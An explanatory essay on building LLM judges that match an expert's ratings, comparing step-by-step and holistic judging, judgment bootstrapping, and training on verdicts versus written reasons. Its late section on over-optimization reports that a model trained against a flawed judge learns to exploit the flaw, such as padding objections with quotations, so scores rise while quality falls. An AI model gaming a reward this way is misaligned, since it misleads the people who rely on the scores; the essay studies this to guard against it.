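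Ruth's pipeline multiplies its scores, which is even harsher than taking the lowest one. Four scores of 0.7, for example, multiply to 0.24. Multiplying makes sense for centrality and strength because both are shares. If an argument gets 90% of its support from a claim, and the objection removes 65% of a reader's confidence in that claim, the argument has lost roughly 59% of its support. Clarity and originality aren't shares of anything, so this reason for multiplying doesn't apply to them.

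### How errors add up

If a judge makes ten yes/no checks, each with 95% accuracy and independent mistakes, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Getting all ten right 95% of the time would require about 99.5% accuracy on each check.

The harm this does depends on how the judge combines the results of its checks. If work has to pass every check, the judge will reject faultless work 40% of the time. It will also reject about 97% of work with a single fault, either because it catches the fault or because it raises a false alarm about something else. Such a judge is useful for filtering out bad work but discards a lot of good work.

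When the score is an average of the checks, one mistaken check lowers it by only one point out of ten. But a score of 9 can mean either that the work is sound and the judge made a mistake, or that the judge correctly found one flaw and the flaw is fatal.

An LLM's mistakes probably aren't independent. If it misidentifies the claim under attack, it will tend to misjudge both centrality and strength. When mistakes cluster like this, the LLM judges more than 60% of the works without error but makes several errors on each of the rest.

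### Fatal flaws and missing steps

For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three LLMs sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment on a case. According to Nagl, an LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the three drafts 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for cardinal errors, any one of which is enough to fail an answer. Karp and colleagues remark that law needs judgments that are "always correct", not just "correct on average".

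The scores alone don't show whether the LLM judge missed the errors or noticed them and deducted too little. A better combination rule would help only if the judge noticed them. Legal scholars recommend that examiners define cardinal errors before they grade, but nobody has tested whether this would have changed the Polish scores. For Ruth's judge, the developer could ask her which faults are fatal to an objection, then look for objections with one of those faults that she still rated highly. Any such objection would show that the fault isn't always fatal.

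Some steps don't apply to every piece of work. Nagl gives the example of an exam in which the answer to question A, worth four points, determines whether question B, worth six, arises. A student who defensibly concludes that it doesn't has nothing to write about B. She can get at most four points if the examiner marks her out of ten, but if he marks her out of four, she can get full marks for much less work than the other students did. No formula can determine which is fairer, so the examiner has to decide. A student who wrongly concludes that B doesn't arise raises a different problem, because under German law examiners may not penalize the same error again in the steps that depend on it.

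A judge of objections needs similar rules. An objection that points out a contradiction needs no evidence, so the judge has to recognize such objections and skip the step that scores evidence.

### Judging one step at a time

Judging in steps still has advantages. "Does this complaint apply to every alternative?" is a narrower question than "How good is this objection?", and a developer can see which answer was wrong, as with the objection about scarce livers. Separate steps also reduce the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every score. Some of it remains because the LLM reads the same objection at each step, and the objection's style may lower its score every time.

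In 2020 the research nonprofit Ought tested step-by-step judgment with human judges, calling it factored evaluation. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. The expert then built a tree of evidence, with quotations supporting the claim or smaller claims beneath it, and another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought used a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step passed.

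| Depth of tree | What the judges had | Accuracy | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 0.55 | 8% |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 0.65 | 36% |
| 2 | Smaller claims, each with quotations | 0.69 | 42% |

The analysis covers 49 trees, so the difference in accuracy between depths 1 and 2 is about two claims, and Ought doesn't treat it as established. The judges also disagreed widely. Ought fitted two settings after seeing the results: which of the judges' estimates to use for each step, and how high that estimate had to be. Other settings gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55. The low share of true claims accepted is to be expected from a weakest-link rule with unreliable steps.

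The gain from depth 0 to depth 1 mainly shows that judges do better with evidence than without it. To find out whether judging in steps is better than judging the whole, Ought would have needed similar judges to read entire reviews.

LLMs have since made it practical to check every step. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge each step of a math solution and another to judge solutions only by their final answers. Choosing among many attempted solutions, the step-by-step model picked a correct one for 78% of problems, and the other model did so for 72%. With the step-by-step model, they scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were right. This method suits mathematics much better than essays, because one invalid step can ruin a proof.

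Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested LLM judges on material closer to essays: the work of AI research agents, which search for information and write reports. They planted a single error in either the record of the research or the final report. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the altered version. The table gives the percentage of errors that four judges detected when they scored several qualities and averaged the scores.

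| Judge | Whole research record | One step at a time | Whole report | One passage at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

Smaller pieces also helped when the judges gave one overall score. Across all 16 comparisons, the gain ranged from 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points.

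The test favors close reading, however. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept each error small and confined to one place. They also counted ties as failures, so a judge that gave both versions of a long report 8 out of 10 got no credit. Qwen3-32B's score of zero on whole research records suggests that such ties were common. Judging the whole worked better for a few errors that are hard to see up close, such as a report that drifts off its topic. Because the errors were planted, the study shows whether a judge notices a flaw but not whether it would weigh the flaw as an expert would.

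Ruth's pipeline divides the judgment into questions, unlike Wang and colleagues, who divided the work into passages. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* is more relevant to her pipeline because it compares one call per criterion with a single call for all the criteria. Putting all the criteria in one call made the judges less accurate in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria that weren't near the end of the list, while the larger one changed much less. The study took the majority vote of three stronger LLMs as the correct answer, so separate calls brought weak judges closer to strong ones, and a current frontier model might gain very little from them.

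### Qualities of the whole

Some of Ought's true claims failed because the evidence for them was spread across a review. In one paragraph, Ebert describes everything that goes wrong for a film's heroine. The paragraph as a whole is favorable, but no single sentence praises the film, so a judge who sees only a short quotation can't tell that Ebert liked it.

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, distinguishes *a* quality, such as clarity, from quality in general, which belongs to the work as a whole. In analytic grading, a teacher scores fixed criteria and combines the scores, often by a method he calls "rate-weight-sum". In holistic grading, the teacher develops an appreciation of the whole work, grades the work, and only then explains the grade by referring to criteria. Sadler claims that the two methods would give many works different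 grades even if teachers made no mistakes, because a fixed list often misses what is special about a particular piece.

He makes an exception for work whose criteria cover everything that matters. A solution to a technical problem, for example, may only need to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases.

The effect of one criterion can also depend on another. Brevity improves an objection that is obviously right but weakens one that needs an argument, and a weighted sum gives it the same credit either way. A developer can add a special rule for brevity, but ten criteria form 45 pairs, and the developer couldn't tell from Ruth's 60 building cases which pairs matter.

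Sadler concedes that his comparison assumes each work has a true appraisal, which raises the question of what that appraisal would be. A developer who only wants to match Ruth can avoid this problem by using her ratings as the standard. If rules fitted to separate scores repeatedly fail to match her ratings while a single overall judgment comes close, Sadler's explanation becomes more plausible.

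### The RAND comparison

The research organization RAND has published a direct comparison of this kind. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tried five methods with five LLMs:

- **Single rubric:** The LLM gets the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
- **Metaprompting:** An LLM first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** The LLM answers a separate yes/no question about each required element, and the yeses are the score.
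- **Criteria decomposition:** The LLM scores weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimization:** Software searches for wording that reduces the errors.

Experts had already graded the four test sets, which contained school essays, answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbots' responses to harmful requests (the HarmBench benchmark). Dev and colleagues measured the average distance from the experts' scores as a fraction of the scale.

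Their headline result is a reduction in this error of 9 to 25 percentage points with a single rubric, compared with weaker LLMs using the same rubric. This shows that better models grade better, but it doesn't compare a single rubric with splitting. The next table gives the error for splitting on the two test sets where the team tried criteria decomposition.

| LLM | Essays, single rubric | Essays, split | HarmBench, single rubric | HarmBench, split |
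|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

Splitting the judgment into subcriteria did worse than judging as a whole in all ten comparisons, although GPT-4.1 nearly tied on the essays. The gap is very large on HarmBench, perhaps because the human graders judged only whether the chatbot did the harmful thing. A judge that scores nine subcriteria may give partial credit to a chatbot that refused.

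An LLM, o4-mini, produced the criteria by dividing each existing rubric into two or three criteria with three subcriteria each, without using experts' accounts of how they grade. Software then chose the weights that worked best on 85 artificial examples, which GPT-4.1 had written and o4-mini had scored. A person reviewed the result and changed nothing. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely. The study is therefore good evidence against having an LLM split a rubric and tuning the weights on artificial examples, but much weaker evidence against a pipeline that follows Ruth's own steps and fits the weights to her ratings.

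The list-of-items method gave mixed results. On the biology answers, where each question came with a list of required elements, separate yes/no questions reduced the error for the three weaker LLMs (from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. On the records of agents ordering DNA, all five LLMs did worse with separate questions. Together with the results on separate calls, this suggests that splitting mostly helps models that have trouble applying several criteria at once. All five LLMs are now old, and current models should have less trouble with this.

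### Rubrics and pairs in law

Nagl concludes that nothing improves an LLM's agreement with human graders of legal answers more than a rubric written for the particular task. For a set of 71 German criminal-law papers, an LLM's weighted kappa with the graders was 0.31 without guidance and 0.60 with a sample solution and marking scheme. (The same additions made another model worse.)

That finding is about the rubric's content, which a developer can give the evaluator without splitting the judgment into steps. Nagl cites a study by Kevin Cope and colleagues of 205 student answers from four American law exams. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only a bare prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Scoring each element of the rubric separately brought no further improvement.

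Comparing two answers is another way to judge them as wholes. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as analytical depth and nuance. For some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer with a rubric written by other legal experts. For the rest, they picked the better answer in each pair.

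| | Rubric | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level won | 54% | 67% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per assessment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap in correlation looks much larger than the gap in the first row because pooling judgments cancels errors. Each pair of levels in a task had about 17 judgments, and if each is right 67% of the time, together they usually give the right order.

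These results don't establish that judging an answer as a whole works better than judging it by criteria. The lawyers who used rubrics scored one answer at a time, while those who judged whole answers compared two. Nobody gave a single answer one overall score, so the study can't separate the effect of comparing from the effect of judging the whole. When Yang and colleagues compared the levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties, so these rubrics may have covered the wrong things. The better answers were also longer. The team had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which answer was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the pairwise advantage over chance was associated with length. Length may be part of what makes a legal answer good, but lawyers may also have used it as a shortcut. On the real student exams in Cope's study, pairwise comparison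 using the rubric did no better than rubric scores.

GPT-5.4 also recovered the intended order better when it compared answers in pairs than when it used rubrics, partly because of how the rubric points were combined. It gave better answers more points, but its deductions for faults cancelled the gain. When Yang and colleagues left out the deductions, GPT-5.4's rubric scores followed the intended order much better, while the lawyers' scores hardly changed.

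A preference between two answers provides neither a grade nor reasons that a student could contest. A developer could still use such comparisons to approximate Ruth's ratings. If the LLM ranks a new objection above several that she rated 0.2 and below several that she rated 0.4, the new objection probably deserves about 0.3.

### One prompt or four steps

To find out how splitting the judgment into steps affects Ruth's judge, the developer can put the instructions for all four steps into one prompt and ask for a single rating. Like the pipeline, this prompt contains everything Ruth said about her reasoning. The developer should correct its ratings with the 60 building cases, as in the test against the rubric, and then compare the prompt with the pipeline on held-out objections.

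If the single prompt matches Ruth better, the steps can still help catch its mistakes. The developer can run both versions on new objections and send her only those where the two ratings differ by more than, say, 0.2. These are likely to include objections with one fatal flaw and many small merits.

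## Whether experts' reasons add anything to their verdicts

Suppose the developer had never recorded or interviewed Ruth. The developer could still train a model on her silent ratings alone to predict new ones. This verdict-only model needs no transcripts or criteria, and Ruth doesn't have to know why she rates as she does. If it matches her ratings as closely as the pipeline does, interviewing her was a waste of her time.

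A model could even learn habits that she couldn't describe in an interview, such as marking down prose that sounds like a chatbot's.

### An equation in place of the expert

The equations that psychologists fitted to experts' ratings to infer their weights can also replace the experts, a practice called judgment bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) Suppose a colleague scores four objections for centrality (c) and strength (s), and Ruth rates them. The weighted sum that comes closest to her ratings is:

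$\hat{y} = -0.2 + 0.5c + 0.5s$

| Centrality | Strength | Ruth's rating | Weighted sum | Centrality × strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

The weighted sum is off by 0.1 on every rating. If Ruth was just careless, the sum may rate these objections better than she did, because it applies her usual weights every time. But if she multiplies the two scores, the sum leaves out part of her skill. Multiplication comes within 0.06 of all four ratings, but four are too few to show which explanation is right.

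### Models that beat the people they copy

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) tested bootstrapping on the MMPI, the questionnaire Kleinmuntz's expert had read aloud from. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Hospitals had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, using the questionnaire's 11 scores and ignoring the diagnoses. He then checked how well the ratings and the equations predicted the diagnoses.

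| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Equation fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Equation fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Goldberg's equations beat 25 of the 29 psychologists they imitated when he fitted and tested them on the same patients. When he fitted each equation to only 86 profiles and tested it on the other 775, it still beat the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

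An equation is more consistent than the person it models because it doesn't get tired or distracted. On Goldberg's figures, this consistency raised the typical equation's correlation by about 0.07, but the equation lost about 0.05 by leaving out accurate judgments that no weighted sum could reproduce. Averaging 29 people's judgments had already removed most of their inconsistency, so an equation fitted to the average had nothing to gain from being consistent.

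Clinicians at the time believed that reading these profiles depended on patterns among the scores that a weighted sum can't represent. Either the psychologists used these patterns less than they thought, or the patterns helped very little. A developer who built a pipeline around their stated method might have done worse than one who ignored it.

Robyn Dawes found something similar in graduate admissions in 1971, and gives the figures in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Faculty members rated students some years after they entered the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated with the faculty's ratings at 0.19. An equation fitted to the committee's ratings, using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college, correlated with them at 0.25.

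Goldberg's study is much better evidence than the 0.19 correlation, which covers only 23 of the 111 students because the committee's rating scale had changed over the years. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also admitted everyone in the sample, so the figure doesn't reflect any success it had in turning away weak applicants.

### Predicting the expert and predicting the truth

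These results concern how well judgments match the truth, or a diagnosis or later rating that stands in for it. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, separates bootstrapping models, fitted to the judge's predictions, from actuarial models, fitted to the outcomes. Nobody can fit an actuarial model to objections, because there is no record of which ones were really good. A developer could fit an equation to Ruth's ratings and hope that it rates objections better than she does, but couldn't check whether it does.

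If the aim is to match Ruth, the equation's consistency is less of an advantage, because the test counts her slips as the equation's errors. The relevant figure from Goldberg's study is the typical correlation between the equations' predictions and the psychologists' judgments, which was 0.77.

Goldberg writes that equations for predicting a judge's ratings usually do about as well as the judge's own repeated ratings. The ceiling on agreement is higher than that, which leaves some room for reasons to help. If a psychologist's repeated ratings correlate at 0.77, the ceiling is √0.77, or about 0.88.

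Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found that the exact weights hardly matter for predicting outcomes. They gave each feature a random weight, fixing only whether it counted for or against. Across five data sets, these equations did about as well on average as the ones fitted to judges. Equal weights did better still, with a correlation of 0.48 for the Oregon students. Different weighted sums of the same features tend to produce similar rankings. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y correlates with 2X + Y at 0.80.

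So a developer who knew only which features Ruth cares about, and whether each counts for or against, would have most of what an equation needs. That is a reason to talk to her. The studies by Goldberg and Dawes started with features that somebody had already chosen and measured, and Dawes thinks experts are much better at that work than at combining the results.

His best example comes from Hillel Einhorn, who in 1972 had doctors examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. A judge that copied the doctors' overall ratings perfectly would therefore have been useless for predicting survival.

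### Stated rules against fitted equations

A more direct test is to build one model from what people say and another from what they decide, then see which matches their decisions better. Larcker and Lessig (1983), in *An Examination of the Linear and Retrospective Process Tracing Approaches to Judgment Modeling*, had 31 people decide whether to buy each of 45 stocks, given six facts about each. They fitted a linear equation to each person's decisions. After the experiment, each person explained how he or she had decided, and Larcker and Lessig built a second model from that account. Both kinds of model predicted the decisions, but those built from the accounts reproduced them better.

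This result favors reasons, and it is more striking because the accounts were retrospective and covered 45 similar decisions, conditions that Ericsson and Simon warned about. However, the two models differed in form as well as in source. Someone who says "I never buy if the debt is high" has stated a cutoff, which a model based on her account can include but a weighted sum can't. A decision tree fitted to her 45 decisions might have found the same cutoff without asking her. The regression also had few decisions to fit. Dawes recommends 15 to 20 cases per feature before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, or 90 to 120 decisions for six facts.

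In 1979 Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz argued that a regression equation and a model built from think-aloud protocols can describe the same judgment at different levels of detail. If someone rejects a stock and stops reading about it as soon as she sees high debt, an equation fitted to her decisions will give debt a large negative weight. It will predict most of her decisions without representing the order in which she read the information. The equation's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that her account of how she decides is false.

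In 1997, Brian Clauser and colleagues got the opposite result from Larcker and Lessig when they scored doctors managing simulated patients on a computer. One scoring method applied experts' stated rules for sorting performances into levels. The other used regression weights fitted to experts' ratings, and its scores agreed better with those ratings. But the regression also used experts' classifications of how helpful or risky each possible action was. The comparison mainly suggests that experts should supply the features and leave the weights to regression, which fits Dawes's view.

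### A judge trained only on ratings

An LLM can read an objection without anyone first turning the text into features. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used this to train Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, as a judge on LMCA, the dataset of rated critiques. The training data included the experts' ratings but no explanations.

The judge rates a critique without writing any reasoning first. The team asks it for a single digit from 0 to 9 and reads the probability it gives to each digit. The rating is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities, so an even split between 3 and 4 gives 3.5. Training shifts the probabilities toward the expert's rating and penalizes small errors much less than large ones.

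The team measured error as the weighted share of critique pairs that the model ranked in the wrong order. Training improved the model's performance on unseen critiques across five splits of the data. The trained model closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model.

The team had also stopped training too early. They trained again on one of the five divisions for four times as many passes through the data:

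| Training | Critiques used | Error on new critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.111 |
| 3 passes | 343 | 0.076 |
| 12 passes | 262 | 0.053 |

The longer training cut the error by about another 30%, to less than half the untrained model's, even though the team used fewer critiques because they had set some aside for validation. In a separate small evaluation, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first. The two models were tested on different critiques, so the results don't show that the trained model caught up. The mid-sized model made these gains with a few hundred ratings, and 343 ratings take about 57 hours at ten minutes each.

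Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques, especially ones that LLMs had written. Among the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or higher to 29% of those written by LLMs and 10% of those written by humans. After training, it gave none of them such a high score.

The model may therefore have learned only to distrust chatbot prose, so the team tested it on reworded critiques. The improvement remained, which rules out simple memorizing of phrases, but some superficial clues also remain after rewording. For example, a long critique usually stays long, and length is a clue to quality in LMCA.

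The team says it left out explanations because LMCA contains few comments from its raters, and because writing out good reasoning for every critique would take an expert far more effort than rating it. It trained no judge with explanations for comparison, so the results show that verdicts alone are very useful, but not how much Ruth's reasons would add.

### Reasons that an LLM invents

If explanations cost too much to collect, an LLM could generate them. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang and colleagues took works that people had rated, such as short stories and student essays, and had an LLM reason about and rate each one 16 times. For each work, they kept only the first piece of reasoning that ended in the human rating.

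The match is weak evidence that a person reasoned the same way. On a five-point scale, an LLM that picked ratings at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 tries about 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match guarantees nothing. They wanted to know whether the invented reasons were useful, and they never compared them with anyone's real ones.

To find out, they trained an LLM with 8 billion parameters on the ratings, with and without the invented reasons. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation with human ratings for four of the eight tasks, and the average across all eight.

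| Task | Before training | Ratings alone | Ratings with invented reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of stories | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Engagement of stories | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Correctness of chatbot answers | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.297 |
| Average of eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Invented reasons improved the model's ratings on average, but made it much worse at rating how engaging a story is. Training on ratings alone produced no improvement on average, a very different result from that for the LMCA judge.

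The contrast probably comes more from the training than from the value of ratings. The 8-billion-parameter model normally reasons before it answers, and training it on bare ratings taught it to skip that step. Zhang and colleagues think this is why it did badly. The LMCA team had checked beforehand that their larger model lost little by skipping this reasoning, and they gave partial credit for near misses. So the comparison shows that the smaller model needed to reason before rating, but not that the invented reasons contained any information about the human raters that the ratings lacked.

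The invented reasons also helped without any training. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM use them to rewrite each task's codebook, the instructions given to raters. The LLM turned common patterns of reasoning into steps and listed typical criticisms for each score. With the new codebooks, the average correlation between four commercial LLMs' ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. The study didn't test codebooks rewritten from the works and their ratings alone, so it's unclear how much the reasons contributed.

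For some tasks, an LLM that explained a rating after seeing it produced reasons about as useful for this purpose. Codebooks from such explanations scored 0.376 on the correctness of chatbot answers, compared with 0.370 for the original method. They did worse on how engaging stories were, scoring 0.330 compared with 0.380. Evidently, a reason can improve a judge even if it played no part in producing the verdict.

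The reasons a language model invents don't read much like the ones people give. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice would, and compared its remarks with 630 that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay everything out step by step and then solved the whole problem. Its remarks followed from what came before far more smoothly than the students' did, and giving it more information about the problem widened the difference.

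Experts talk more coherently than novices, so an LLM might imitate Ruth more closely than it would a novice. Another LLM may also find a tidy explanation easier to follow than her "Point four. No, point three." But her hesitation shows that she nearly chose 0.4, and an invented explanation of 0.3 would probably leave that out.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the LLM writes several explanations of a rating and the rater picks the one closest to her own reasoning. This would take Ruth much less time than explaining the rating herself. But she might pick the most sensible explanation rather than the true one, as people did when they defended choices they hadn't made.

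### Written feedback and over-optimization

Developers want to use judges for training LLMs as well as for rating existing work. In training, an LLM produces work, the judge scores it, and the LLM learns to produce whatever scores well. A judge with a small flaw can do well on held-out cases and still fail in training, because the LLM will learn to exploit the flaw. If Ruth's judge overrates objections that quote the argument at length, the LLM will learn to fill its objections with quotations. The judge's scores will then keep rising, even though Ruth would rate the objections lower and lower. Researchers call this over-optimization.

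Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether an expert's written feedback makes a judge more resistant to this. Their expert was an LLM, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote a detailed assessment of a short story and then scored it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the stories and also served as the base model for the judge. The team periodically collected new assessments from the expert and used them to update the judge.

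Training the writer directly on the expert's scores raised the scores the expert gave it by 39 points out of 100, but required roughly 100,000 assessments. The table shows how much of that gain the writer achieved when it learned from the small judge instead.

| What the judge had from the expert | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| The expert's grading instructions | 8% |
| Rubrics written from the expert's assessments | Up to 35% |
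| Training on feedback and scores | About 80%, or all of it with more assessments |
| Training on feedback without scores | About 80% |

When the judge trained on scores without feedback, over-optimization began within 200 training steps after every update, even though this judge received as many assessments as the most successful one. In these results, the expert's reasons were more useful than the verdicts, since leaving out the scores did not hurt performance.

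The comparison has the same weakness as the one by Zhang and colleagues. The judge trained on scores produced a number immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing the assessment may explain some of their resistance, whatever the source of the feedback. Detailed feedback also tends to reveal the verdict, so the judge without scores still received verdicts indirectly. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

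An LLM expert writes its assessment before its score, whereas Ruth may write her feedback after she has made up her mind. The LLM also writes in prose that another LLM can easily imitate, and its feedback costs little more than its scores, while Ruth's costs a lot more.

Ye and Benton repeated the experiment with plans for AI safety research, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as writer and judge and Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training on the expert's full assessments again recovered the whole gain. Rubrics written from the assessments did no better than the plain grading instructions, which recovered 39% of the gain. Developers who plan to put an expert's criteria in a prompt may therefore gain little, because a stronger judge may already know most of what the criteria contain. Showing the judge a few complete assessments in its prompt also worked poorly.

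The LMCA team hopes its judge will eventually help train other models, and expects models exploiting the judge's weaknesses to be a major problem. The judge has low error on held-out critiques, but this gives limited reassurance, because Ye and Benton found that training against a judge whose scores correlated with the expert's sometimes lowered the scores the expert gave.

### Equal hours of expert time

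None of these projects compares experts' real reasons with invented ones and with verdicts alone. Some developers already have the material for part of this comparison. In *Xpertbench*, ByteDance Seed (2026) gave an LLM judge an example answer for each task, with experts' scores and written reasons. The judge agreed with experts in its comparisons 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed, or 76% of the time if there were no ties. ByteDance Seed reports that this judge beat one without examples. The company could easily have tested what the reasons contributed by removing them from the examples and keeping the scores.

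A fuller experiment should give each method the same amount of the expert's time. Suppose Ruth needs ten minutes to rate an objection in silence, and half an hour to rate one aloud and answer questions about it. In 20 hours she can produce 120 silent ratings or 40 ratings with reasons. A developer could use them to build four judges from the same LLM:

| Judge | Ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 120 | None |
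| Many verdicts, invented reasons | 120 | An LLM writes them to fit the ratings |
| Ruth's reasons | 40 | From her transcripts and interviews |
| Few verdicts, invented reasons | The same 40 | An LLM writes them to fit the ratings |

If the judge with Ruth's reasons beats the one with invented reasons for the same 40 objections, she told the developer something that an LLM couldn't guess. The interviews are worth their cost only if the judge with her reasons also beats both judges that had 120 ratings. All four judges should reason in writing before they rate, so that the judge without reasons isn't at the disadvantage it had in the earlier studies.

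The developer could also make mistakes when turning Ruth's transcripts into instructions. Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, avoided this problem by having participants formalize their own strategies. Participants repeatedly chose one of four mobile phones, then described their strategy precisely enough that it could be used to choose phones for them. Ruth could formalize her own strategy after her 40 objections, and the developer could test it alongside the instructions based on her transcripts.

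Testing would require perhaps 200 more silent ratings. If the difference between two judges' errors has a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, the average difference over 200 ratings has a standard error of about 0.008, so a difference of 0.02 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Ruth would spend about 73 hours in all. Five experts would spend about 365 hours, comparable to the several hundred that Forum AI spent on interviews.

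Whether the reasons add anything will probably depend on how much time the experts can give, so the developer should also build judges from five or ten hours of each expert's time. By Dawes's rule, an equation with ten possible features needs 150 to 200 ratings, or at least 25 hours of Ruth's time. If a short interview narrowed the list to four features, 60 to 80 ratings would be enough. With hundreds of ratings, her reasons should matter less. An LLM starts with a fair idea of which features matter, so it may gain less from the interview than an equation would.

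Agreement on those 200 objections won't show which judge is safest to train against. To test that, the developer can train an LLM against each judge to write objections that the judge scores highly, and mix the highest-scoring ones into a single batch. Ruth then rates the batch without knowing which judge each objection was written for.
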